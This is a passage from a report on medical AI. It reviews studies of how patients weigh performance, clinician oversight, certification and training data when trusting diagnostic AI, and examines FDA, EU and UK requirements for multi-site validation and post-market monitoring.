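Bracic and colleagues write that people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit that included a clinician, but the figure is in percentage points. People chose one visit from each pair, so the average visit was chosen 50% of the time. About half of the visits included a clinician. People chose these roughly 59.2% of the time and the others 40.8%, a difference of 18.4 points. In relative terms, they were about 45% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician.

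Improving an AI from specialist level to better than a specialist adds 7.7 points (32.5 − 24.8), about as much as certification by the local hospital. A clinic whose AI already matches specialists could therefore please patients about as much by having the local hospital certify it as by buying a better one. Improving an AI from worse than a general practitioner to equal to one adds far more, 19.1 points, so patients seem to care more about avoiding a bad tool than about getting an outstanding one.

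This may explain why another survey reached almost the opposite conclusion about performance. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025), 596 people in Singapore chose between hypothetical AI systems for a hospital. The quality of the AI's suggestions accounted for only about 9% of their choice, compared with 31.5% for whether the doctor or the AI was responsible for the suggestions, 27.7% for whether anyone could explain them, and 15.9% for whether the system had passed a test for discrimination. Toh and colleagues conclude that explainability, human oversight and fairness matter more to people than whether an AI outperforms doctors.

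But every system in the Singapore survey was at least as good as a doctor. If the American experiment had also left out the worst level of performance, and the other effects had stayed the same, the range for performance would have shrunk from 32.5 points to 13.4, putting it second to the presence of a clinician. This is only a likely explanation for the different results, because the two surveys also differed in country, task and other features.

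Participants in the American experiment would have been about as likely to choose an AI that performed at the level of a general practitioner on its own as a worse one with a clinician in the room. Choosing the worse AI makes sense if the clinician corrects its mistakes, but many of the clinicians in the experiments described earlier did not. Trust ratings mostly followed the choices, except that general-practitioner-level performance raised trust in the diagnosis more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had nearly the same effect on choice. People may want a clinician for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to answer their questions.

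### Whose approval counts?

The Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical centre, represented the national assurance laboratories that some organisations have proposed. Its certification had the same effect as FDA approval, and both had an effect about 3 points larger than certification by the local hospital. This is unfortunate, because only a local test can show whether a tool works on that hospital's patients and scanners. Bracic and colleagues also consider local review perhaps the most relevant to individual patients, and the most vulnerable to a lack of resources.

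The respondents may still have had good reasons for their answers. They read only that a hospital had certified the AI, not how it had tested it, and some may have doubted that their own hospital had the expertise to do so. The Mayo Clinic's result partly reflects its reputation, so an unknown new laboratory might do worse. "FDA approval" may also have sounded stronger than the clearance most devices get, which rests on similarity to an existing product.

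If the effects of endorsements add up, a tool with both FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification would gain 22.2 points, which is less than the 24.8-point difference between a specialist-level tool and one worse than a general practitioner. The experiment did not test whether the effects add up, and a second endorsement might well matter less than the first.

The size of that gap gives patients a reason to care about evidence from several hospitals, although the experiment didn't ask them about it. The respondents took "about the same as a specialist" as a fact about their own visit. In a real clinic, someone would have to show that the claim held there, and multi-site results are among the best ways to do so. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the experiment shows that patients' trust responds to statements about performance, which is weaker than showing that it responds to performance itself.

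### When a developer says nothing

People preferred an AI trained on representative data to one whose training data was not described, by 11.9 points. Surprisingly, they viewed an AI trained on data disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people no less favorably than one whose training data was not described. This information should matter for diagnosing a rash, because Bracic and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic accuracy differs between skin tones.

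People may already suspect the worst of a developer who gives no information, so the bad news only confirms what they assumed. The bad news may also have counted against the AI, while respondents gave the developer credit for honesty. Or the groups may have disagreed, if some white, male or wealthy respondents thought that such data suited them. Men and women showed no significant differences in their preferences, which is some evidence against this last explanation. The experiment was not designed to decide between the three.

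The result favors disclosure, because developers with representative data have something to gain from it and those with unrepresentative data seem to lose nothing. If patients treated test results the same way, companies that had tested their tools at many hospitals would benefit from publishing the details. That is a guess, because the respondents learned only about the data used to build the AI.

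*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025), an Australian experiment, surveyed 802 people aged 40 to 74 who were eligible for screening. They chose between programmes in which the data used to train and validate the AI represented all women, 75% of women or about half of them. Because the options combined training and validation data, the experiment only partly shows how much people value testing. The estimates imply that a programme with data representing all women would be chosen about 56% of the time over an otherwise identical one with data representing half, and that respondents would wait about eight extra days for their results to get the more representative programme.

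Here, less representative data clearly counted against a programme. But every programme came with a figure, so the experiment couldn't show how people react when none is given. In both studies, participants preferred representative data to unrepresentative data.

The Australians cared more about who owned the AI, whether specialists were involved, and how accurate it was. By the same calculation, they would choose a government-owned AI over one owned by an international company 70% of the time, and two specialists assisted by AI over AI alone 76% of the time. They would choose an AI more accurate than all radiologists over one more accurate than 75% of them about 63% of the time.

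Pearce and colleagues also sorted the respondents into three groups. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the sample, and another 42% were averse to AI, especially AI working alone. The paper describes the remaining 18% as people whose preferences rest on concerns such as representation and ownership, but the estimates for this group look unreliable because they imply that its members would prefer a less accurate AI.

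### External validation on a label

One patient study varied the type of testing. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated labels for a smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Such labels briefly summarize for patients what a device does and how well it works. The 340 US participants imagined that their own healthcare provider had recommended the app.

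In the first experiment, each participant compared 16 pairs of labels and said, for each pair, which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight elements, and the table shows how many percentage points each element added to the probability of choosing a device.

| Element of the label | What changed | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Absent → present | 19.3 | 13.3 |
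| Performance | Low → high | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a healthcare provider | Absent → present | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | Absent → present | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-out → opt-in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by experts | Absent → present | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation | Internal → external | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks | Reactive → proactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The factors that most increase trust in a device differ somewhat from those that make people willing to use it. Regulatory approval ranked first for trust but fourth for acceptance, while oversight by a provider ranked third for trust and first for acceptance. A patient may trust an approved device and still want a doctor to check its results before acting on them.

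External validation ranked seventh of eight on both measures. Its effects were statistically significant but small. Replacing internal validation with external validation added 2.8 points to trust, about a seventh of what regulatory approval added.

In the second experiment, participants saw four labels one at a time and rated each device, which is closer to a real decision. Zhu and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, so 1.48 means the odds of a higher rating were 48% greater. Trust in the device's results rose with high performance (1.48) and expert endorsement (1.30). Intention to use it rose with regulatory approval (1.73), high performance (1.59) and provider oversight (1.47). High performance was the only element that clearly raised both. External validation had no detectable effect on either, with ratios of 1.06 and 0.97.

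These ratios probably understate the effects of some elements. Regulatory approval and several other elements made the labels seem more credible, and the statistical model removed that part of their effect by adjusting for credibility. This adjustment can't explain the result for external validation, which did not change credibility either.

Participants often wanted a second opinion even when they trusted the device. They agreed that they would trust the results in 71% of the ratings, but in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. Regulatory approval and provider oversight both made them less likely to seek one.

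### Why did the type of testing matter so little?

The result seems to contradict what patients say in interviews. For example, most of the patients interviewed about the Dutch heart tool said they would trust it only if it was valid. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 313 patients of a public health system in San Francisco that serves many vulnerable people. In their written comments, patients most often mentioned oversight by physicians and rigorous evidence that the tools work. Only 5% of those invited took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

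The labels partly explain this result, because all of them mentioned some form of validation, even those without approval, oversight or endorsement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that words such as "tested and evaluated" reassured people in both versions, particularly as their own provider had supposedly recommended the app. Comparing external validation with no testing at all might have produced a much larger effect.

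The difference between the two kinds of validation is also hard to appreciate without training. Someone who has never heard of a model that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia has little reason to think that testing on held-back patients is inadequate. The labels also gave the device's accuracy separately, and patients who accept that figure may, like the primary care providers in Hendrix's experiment, see no need to ask where it came from.

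Some patients assume that medical AI has already been tested. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a study of AI for reviewing medication, some participants did not need to hear about the tools because they were confident that anything approved for the NHS had been properly tested. Similarly, Drogt and colleagues report that eight of the 20 patients in the Dutch interviews would trust the tool as long as the doctor or specialist did. Two wanted a patient organisation to oversee its use.

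None of these studies varied the number of hospitals that had tested a tool. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the review of 27 choice-experiment studies mentioned earlier, sorted 163 features into categories such as effectiveness, privacy and cost. No category covers the number of test sites, although a study could have included it under a broader heading. The closest evidence is therefore the findings on representative data and certification, and the small effect of external validation.

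Neither representative data nor certification is a close substitute for evidence from several hospitals. Representative data don't guarantee accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner. Certification shows that an institution has approved a tool, but not how many hospitals, if any, the institution tested it at. Patients' preference for certified tools does suggest that many would be content to let someone else judge the evidence, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to learning that accuracy ranged from 60% to 90% between hospitals.

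### Doctors who use AI

A doctor's use of AI can also affect how patients judge the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, people rated the doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16, and ratings of competence and empathy also fell slightly.

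Even administrative AI lowered every rating, which suggests that people were reacting to AI in general and not only to the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The advertisements gave no information about how well the AI worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether such evidence would have restored the ratings. Reis and colleagues call the effects relatively small. An advertisement is also an unusual way to learn about AI, and readers may take it as boasting about the software.

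In a German study, AI's effect on trust depended on what the doctor used it for. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in an image of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis.

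The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the doctor consulted the AI. Trust was 4.87 when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's diagnosis together, and 5.35 when the doctor reached a conclusion before consulting the AI, which was no worse than the 5.17 without AI. Many participants wrote that they worried about doctors relying too heavily on the AI.

That worry is reasonable, because clinicians in other experiments often accepted wrong advice. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, since answering first did not clearly make physicians more accurate in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Showing patients that the doctor judged independently may therefore raise their trust more than it improves the diagnosis. It would still help a patient who wants two separate opinions, provided that the doctor explains what happened when the opinions differed.

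Trust fell more consistently than willingness to follow the doctor's advice, which did not differ significantly between the groups in the first experiment. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every imagined visit ended with a worrying result. A patient who doubts a diagnosis of a detached retina may still agree to treatment to be safe. Doubtful patients might be less willing to follow an AI-assisted "all clear", because they would have to accept doing nothing. Around 70% of the participants were women and the average age was about 25, so older eye patients might respond differently.

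One participant wrote that, "assuming that the AI system has been adequately tested before use", the main concern was how the doctor applied it. Like the participants who trusted the NHS, this person treated testing as something that should already have happened.

Patients are less concerned about their doctors using AI when researchers ask them directly. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus-group participants generally said that their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI, and some would think more highly of one who kept up with technology. Many had known their doctors for years, whereas the doctors in the two experiments were strangers (by design in the German one). A long relationship may well protect a doctor from the small loss of trust seen in the experiments. People may also be unaware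 of how much the mention of AI affects their judgement.

### Low trust to begin with

People who see evidence about a particular AI tool already have a view of the institution using it. *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) analysed a nationally representative survey of 2,039 US adults from the summer of 2023, in which 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. General trust in health systems was not high either, averaging 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 12.

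In the survey, people with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. The odds were about a third lower for people who had experienced discrimination in care. Health literacy and knowledge of what AI can do, measured by a test question, were not associated with trust. The survey can't establish causes, but these results give little reason to expect that teaching patients about AI would by itself make them trust the hospitals that use it. *Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust*, based on the same survey, reports that only about 20% of respondents expected AI to improve their relationship with their doctor.

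Other surveys asked different questions, so comparing them with this one can't show whether trust has risen or fallen.

- A survey published by the Coalition for Health AI in January 2026 found that 51% of respondents trusted healthcare less because of AI and 12% trusted it more. More than 80% said that clear accountability measures would increase their trust. CHAI (2026), as the coalition is known, has proposed national assurance laboratories, so it has an interest in such measures.
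- In San Francisco, about 64% of the patients surveyed by Phelps and colleagues would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors. The question included a doctor, which may partly account for the higher figure.
- Among roughly 13,500 hospital patients in several countries, 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, according to *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*.

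Low trust in institutions is a particular problem for certification, because a certificate from the local hospital can reassure only patients who trust that hospital to judge AI. Independent results from other hospitals might help, since patients would not have to rely on their own hospital's judgment, but they would still have to trust whoever reported the results.

### Do patients ever see this information?

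The experiments prominently displayed information about performance, data and approval, but patients rarely receive it in practice, as Bracic and colleagues acknowledge. Many don't know that AI is involved. Fewer than half of the San Francisco patients had heard of AI being used to diagnose disease, although 92% wanted to know when their own care involved AI tools.

Even within England's NHS, regional networks differed in whether and how they planned to tell patients about AI tools for chest scans before the tools went live, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. Four intended to use posters, leaflets or local and social media, and one was considering contacting patients directly. Two had no plans to inform patients, and another would do so only on request. No formal rule required disclosure, partly because the tools did not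 change how the NHS used patients' data and were not supposed to influence clinical decisions.

The situation is similar in ultrasound. The review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* notes that patients are rarely told when AI contributes materially to a finding, though several US health systems have begun to mention AI in their consent forms for imaging. These forms tell patients that the hospital uses AI, but probably not how accurate it is or where it has been tested.

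Patients differ in how much they want to know about their doctor's use of AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools don't interest the customer, while another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Briefly telling every patient that AI was used, and giving details to those who ask, would suit both.

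Hospitals may hesitate to disclose their use of AI because disclosure can reduce patients' trust. Merely mentioning AI slightly lowered trust in the doctors in the advertisements, and CHAI warns that disclosure may backfire without an explanation of oversight and patient protections. The choice experiments suggest that it would help most to explain how well the tool performs, who checks its output and who has approved it. But a hospital that gives this information only when it is flattering would raise trust without calibrating it. If a tool did poorly at hospitals like the patient's own, an accurate label should make the patient trust it less.

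Labels would also help some patients more than others. In the heart-app study, 84% of ratings described the labels as easy to understand, but 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 38% in the rash experiment. Information about high performance raised trust by 22 points among people with high health literacy and by 11 among those with low health literacy. Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining technical details through their consequences for the patient's care. For a tool tested at several hospitals, a label could replace "externally validated" with the number of cancers the tool missed per 100 at the best hospital, the worst, and the one most like the patient's own. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether patients would find such a label reassuring, alarming or too long.

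## What do regulators require about testing at several sites?

Many patients are content to let someone else judge the evidence, and they are noticeably more likely to choose a tool if the FDA has approved it. Whether approval should reassure them depends on what evidence the FDA reviewed. The FDA does not generally require makers of diagnostic AI to test it at several hospitals. It recommends such tests in a document that is still a draft, and the evidence it expects depends largely on how a product reaches the market.

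### Three routes to the American market

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 AI devices that had entered the US market through three routes by July 2023.

| Route | Intended for | What the maker has to show | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 668 (96.7%) |
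| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | Devices that pose a substantial risk of illness or injury | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest review | 3 (0.4%) |

On the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, a company names a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale. It then argues that its own product is *substantially equivalent*, meaning as safe and effective as the predicate. If the product detects fluid around the lungs on X-rays, for example, the company has to show that it does as well as the older tool, but not that patients benefit from it. A study at ten hospitals would help to show equivalence, but a test on stored X-rays from two might be enough. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that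 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people.

Predicates can differ a good deal from the new product. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze the public summaries of 1,227 AI devices. One device for the heart and lungs had a predicate for the heart and bladder. The model identified major changes to the algorithm or software features in about two-thirds of the devices, though its answers on this point matched those of human readers only 76% of the time. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the AI devices cleared on this route descend from devices without AI.

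Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, worry that gaps in the evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next. If the first device was tested on data from one hospital, a second may match it there and a third may match the second, without anyone having checked how any of them performs with different scanners.

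The De Novo route can interrupt such a chain. A De Novo device has no predicate, so its maker has to supply evidence about the device itself. Hekler and Buettner cite LumineticsCore, for diabetic eye disease, and Paige Prostate, for prostate cancer, both of which were tested prospectively at several sites. The FDA can also attach *special controls*, requirements for every later device of the same type. If it made multi-site testing a special control, later makers would have to do it even on the 510(k) route. The strength of the evidence behind a cleared tool may therefore depend on what the FDA required of an unrelated company years earlier.

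### How many sites are enough?

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit. It recommends that test data generally come from sites not involved in development, which this report calls external validation. The draft describes a single test site as generally inadequate for showing that the data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". A mix of large academic and community hospitals would make the sample more representative.

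The FDA also wants makers to name the sites in their submission and to analyse results by site and by equipment, such as the brand of camera. It recommends putting this breakdown on the product's label. Such a label could have warned the Swiss screening programme about its Philips machines. The draft also describes the problem that Zech and colleagues found, in which models learn to recognise a particular scanner or clinic instead of the disease.

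Three sites are still very few. If a tool fails at one hospital in five, testing it at three hospitals picked at random has a 51% chance of missing every failure. With ten hospitals, the chance falls to 11%. Three sites also give almost no information about how much accuracy varies. In the earlier prediction interval example, going from five sites to three raises the multiplier from 3.18 to 12.7, and the interval then covers every AUROC from worse than chance to perfect. Following the recommendation can reveal that a tool works only where its developers built it, but not how well a tool will work at the next hospital.

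Analysing results by site doesn't entirely solve this, because the FDA judges a study mainly against goals the maker sets in advance for the main results. Unless the maker claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup, the study doesn't need to include enough patients from that subgroup to measure performance reliably. A tool could meet its overall goal despite a poor result at one hospital, and that result might come from so few patients that a reviewer could reasonably attribute it to chance.

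For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares doctors' accuracy with and without the tool. This is sensible because doctors often follow wrong advice. But the tool may affect a few recruited readers differently from doctors in a busy department, and a study that uses images from ten hospitals may not include doctors from all ten.

The FDA is cautious about foreign data, because patients and medical practice elsewhere may differ from those in the United States. It warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. A company with good results from a dozen European hospitals could therefore still need US data. The Jordanian clinicians doubted results from Western patients for the same reason.

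None of this is binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, and a maker could depart from them if it had a good reason.

### When the model changes after the test

A company may want to retrain its model after learning that it performs badly on one make of scanner. A significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which gives the company a reason to delay the fix. To avoid this, the company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application, describing which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan and the application together, and the company can then make the changes covered by the plan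 without a new submission.

The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that companies can use these plans on all three routes, but some modifications still require a new submission.

These plans should make tools better, but they make multi-site evidence harder to use. A study at ten hospitals tests one version of a model, and a hospital that reads the study two years later may be buying another. The results stay informative if the plan requires the company to retest each version at varied sites. If the company retests only on its own stored images, nobody will know whether an update helped at one hospital and hurt at another. Buyers should ask which version produced the published results.

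### Software that the FDA does not review

Some software that helps clinicians make decisions needs no FDA clearance. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that software fails the first criterion if it analyses medical images or signals. Tools that read X-rays, mammograms or photographs of the retina therefore remain under FDA review.

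The other criteria cover software that works with medical information, such as a patient's history and laboratory results, and makes recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these criteria in January 2026. It had objected to software that offered a single recommendation instead of several options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". The revised guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is in force in late 2026. The day after releasing it, the agency withdrew older guidance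 on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

In an example from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and blood tests can now avoid review. It counts as a device if it predicts an imminent event or uses inputs that nobody has validated.

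The line between exempt and reviewed software may be harder to draw in practice. Hekler and Buettner list a widely used sepsis model as exempt from review, although sepsis is among the most immediate dangers a hospital patient can face. The VOCAL-Penn liver score would probably qualify for exemption more easily, but its developers and other researchers tested it in several health systems anyway. For exempt software, the amount of multi-site evidence depends on what developers choose to collect and what hospitals require.

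The exemption is also based on the assumption that clinicians will check a recommendation if they can. In Chanda's experiment, physicians often accepted wrong answers even when they had access to the sources, so the opportunity to check the software is a weak substitute for evidence that it works.

### What do the public records show?

Independent researchers cannot see what companies submit to the FDA, so they work from the decision summaries that the agency publishes. These summaries average 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. When a summary doesn't give the number of test sites, researchers cannot tell from it whether the company tested the tool at one hospital or at ten.

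In 2021, Wu and colleagues read the summaries of 130 devices by hand. Few of these described prospective or multi-site studies, according to Li and colleagues. A larger 2024 count by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, cited by Hekler and Buettner, covered 521 devices. Of these, 22 had been through randomised trials, 148 had prospective validation and 144 had retrospective validation, which uses stored data. At least 207 devices, or 40%, were in none of these groups.

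Of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 564 (82%) didn't give the number of test sites. Among the 127 that did, the median was four sites, and the middle half ranged from two to seven. Where summaries reported the sample size, the median was 300 people. Split evenly across four sites, that is 75 people each. Even if half of them had the disease, each site would contribute fewer than 40 cases, well short of the 100 to 200 usually recommended for a validation study. Sensitivity was reported in 24% of the summaries and specificity in 22%, so a hospital often couldn't learn even the average accuracy from them.

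Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries mentioning a test at two or more sites rose from 20% in the early years to over 50%, while the share with prospective testing stayed near 10%. These figures come from the language model. Compared with Wu's hand-made labels, it recognised 90% of the multi-site studies but wrongly counted 15% of the other devices as multi-site. If these error rates stayed the same over time, the corrected rise would be from about 7% to 47%. The trend is therefore probably real, although it could reflect fuller reporting as well as more testing.

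This is compatible with Lin's less encouraging figure, because Lin and colleagues pooled all years up to mid-2023 and counted only summaries that gave a number of sites. A summary that only mentions "multiple clinical sites" would still meet Li's definition. Neither count shows how many makers published a separate result for each site, which is what a buyer most needs.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) searched 519 reports from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness, robustness and universality, and found the reporting limited and uneven. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival or disability. Radiology had three registered trials for 1,059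 devices.

The phrase "3 actually tested on patient outcomes" in the paper's title is a stronger claim than the method can support. The researchers found the trials through links on FDA pages and the publications through automated searches. They would probably have missed a trial that began after clearance in another country, or one published under a product's new name. They acknowledge that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, because the FDA also has unpublished information.

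Unpublished evidence is of little use to a hospital, though. A radiologist in a community hospital can't be reassured by good results at similar hospitals if they are in a confidential file. Publishing them would also cost far less than running new studies, since many companies must already have the numbers. Lin and colleagues found that the makers of 28% of the devices cleared since 2021 had put test data online, compared with 2% of those cleared earlier. But only 32% of the newer devices had a related peer-reviewed paper, compared with 44% of the older ones, perhaps because researchers had had less time to study them.

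### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Under the main law, the Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes most healthcare uses. Hekler and Buettner explain that makers will have to go through an assessment before sale and provide detailed instructions for use, including the tool's known limitations and its performance in specific groups of patients.

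The Act, as adopted, would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

Hekler and Buettner contrast the Act's preventive approach with the FDA's preference for rapid market access. This is a fair description of the two sets of rules, but a European CE mark has not always meant stronger evidence. Their table lists a Google tool for skin lesions that obtained the mark in the lowest risk class based only on retrospective reader studies. The duties they describe also do not include a minimum number of test hospitals, and results for specific patient groups would not reveal a problem with one make of scanner.

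The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is considering how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on discussions in October 2026 about rules better suited to such products. "Streamlined" could mean fewer tests before sale, which would probably reduce the amount of multi-site evidence, or clearer rules about which tests count, which might increase it.

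### Would stricter rules delay useful tools?

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's earlier guidance on decision support similarly argued that the agency had held back innovation by imposing conditions with no clear basis in law.

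The Chamber represents device makers, who would pay for the extra tests, but its argument still has merit. If a tool finds cancers that doctors miss, each month of testing means some patients are diagnosed later.

The size of the loss depends on how often tools fail. Suppose 100 hospitals want to install a tool. At 80 of them it would help doctors find five extra cancers a year, and at the other 20 it would cause them to miss ten a year. The table compares three policies by the net number of extra cancers found.

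| Policy | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Release the tool everywhere | 200 | 200 |
| Release it everywhere, and withdraw it after six months where it fails | 300 | 400 |
| Test it for a year, then release it only where it works | 0 | 400 |

Testing first makes up for the delay by the end of the second year. If the tool failed at only five hospitals, releasing it everywhere would find 425 extra cancers a year, and perfect testing would raise that by 50. It would then take eight and a half years of use to make up for the delay, and few models stay on the market unchanged for that long.

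The example favors testing by assuming that a year's work would identify every hospital where the tool fails. But it also assumes that testing takes a year, which is realistic for a trial but probably too long for a study with stored data. Basar and colleagues tested a product on 940 stored cases from four hospitals. Requiring a similar study from every maker would delay products much less than requiring trials, so delay is a much weaker argument against multi-site validation than against trials.

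Some evidence also links testing before sale to fewer problems later. Li and colleagues found that devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had a 57% lower rate of first reported problems. They rightly call the analysis exploratory, because companies that test their products carefully may also build them more carefully, and some kinds of device break more easily than others.

Without a rule, companies have little reason to do more than the minimum. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward startups for obtaining clearance, while a trial is expensive and might go badly. Hospitals could change this by refusing to buy tools that lack results from several sites, but many hospitals would have to refuse.

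### Monitoring after release

In the example, the best policy is to release the tool at once and withdraw it wherever it fails, provided someone notices the failures. Monitoring is also the only way to detect a decline in performance caused by a new scanner or a change in patients. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that testing before sale may not fully control such risks.

Makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions connected with their devices. The draft says they should generally also have a plan for tracking performance, but whether the FDA requires one depends on the route to market. The FDA can make a plan a condition of premarket approval or a special control for a new De Novo device type. For 510(k) devices, it generally does not require a plan unless a special control or particular circumstances call for one. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which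 has the lightest testing, so the FDA is least likely to require monitoring for the devices that most need it.

The existing reports are also poorly suited to finding a drop in accuracy. Lin and colleagues counted 489 reported events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Forty devices had been recalled. Judging by the examples that Lin and colleagues list, about eight of these gave wrong or misleading results, such as false negatives, incorrect measurements or flipped images that could lead to a misdiagnosis. Most of the others had faults such as a short battery life or lost data. The other devices may also have been inaccurate without anyone noticing, because a missed cancer may not come to light for months, whereas staff notice at once when a machine won't start.

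Detecting such errors requires following patients up and comparing results between hospitals. The company has the duty to monitor but the hospitals have the records, so neither can do it well alone. A regulator that wants monitoring to replace testing before sale would therefore have to require an arrangement for sharing outcomes and set a date by which the company must publish results for each site. Otherwise, the outcome described in the first row of the table is likely.

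Some proposals would regulate products differently depending on where hospitals use them. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate framework for models built in academic hospitals. This fits the case for local validation, but it would need a firm limit because successful models rarely stay in one hospital. The FDA's request for comments on generative AI also drew sharply competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

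### Clearance as a sign of quality

510(k) clearance means that the FDA accepted the maker's case that a tool is equivalent to an older device for a stated use. The maker also has to report serious problems. Clearance gives a radiologist some assurance, because an uncleared product that reads X-rays may have had no outside scrutiny.

Clearance provides much less information about whether the tool will help. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the arteries of the heart, notes that clearance does not certify that a device benefits patients or that current devices agree with each other. Two cleared tools can give different measurements for the same patient, so a doctor who switches between them may think that the disease has changed. Computer-aided detection for mammograms, a well-known example, reached the market before anyone knew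 how it would perform in everyday use.

Patients are even more likely to read too much into FDA clearance. The experiments described earlier asked them about "FDA approval" or "regulatory approval", but only three of Lin's 691 devices had been through premarket approval. A patient who assumes a device went through trials like those for a new drug will usually be wrong. Clearance is even weaker evidence outside the United States, because the FDA asks whether test data represent American patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that clearance often leads to sales in poorer countries, where nobody may have tested the tool.

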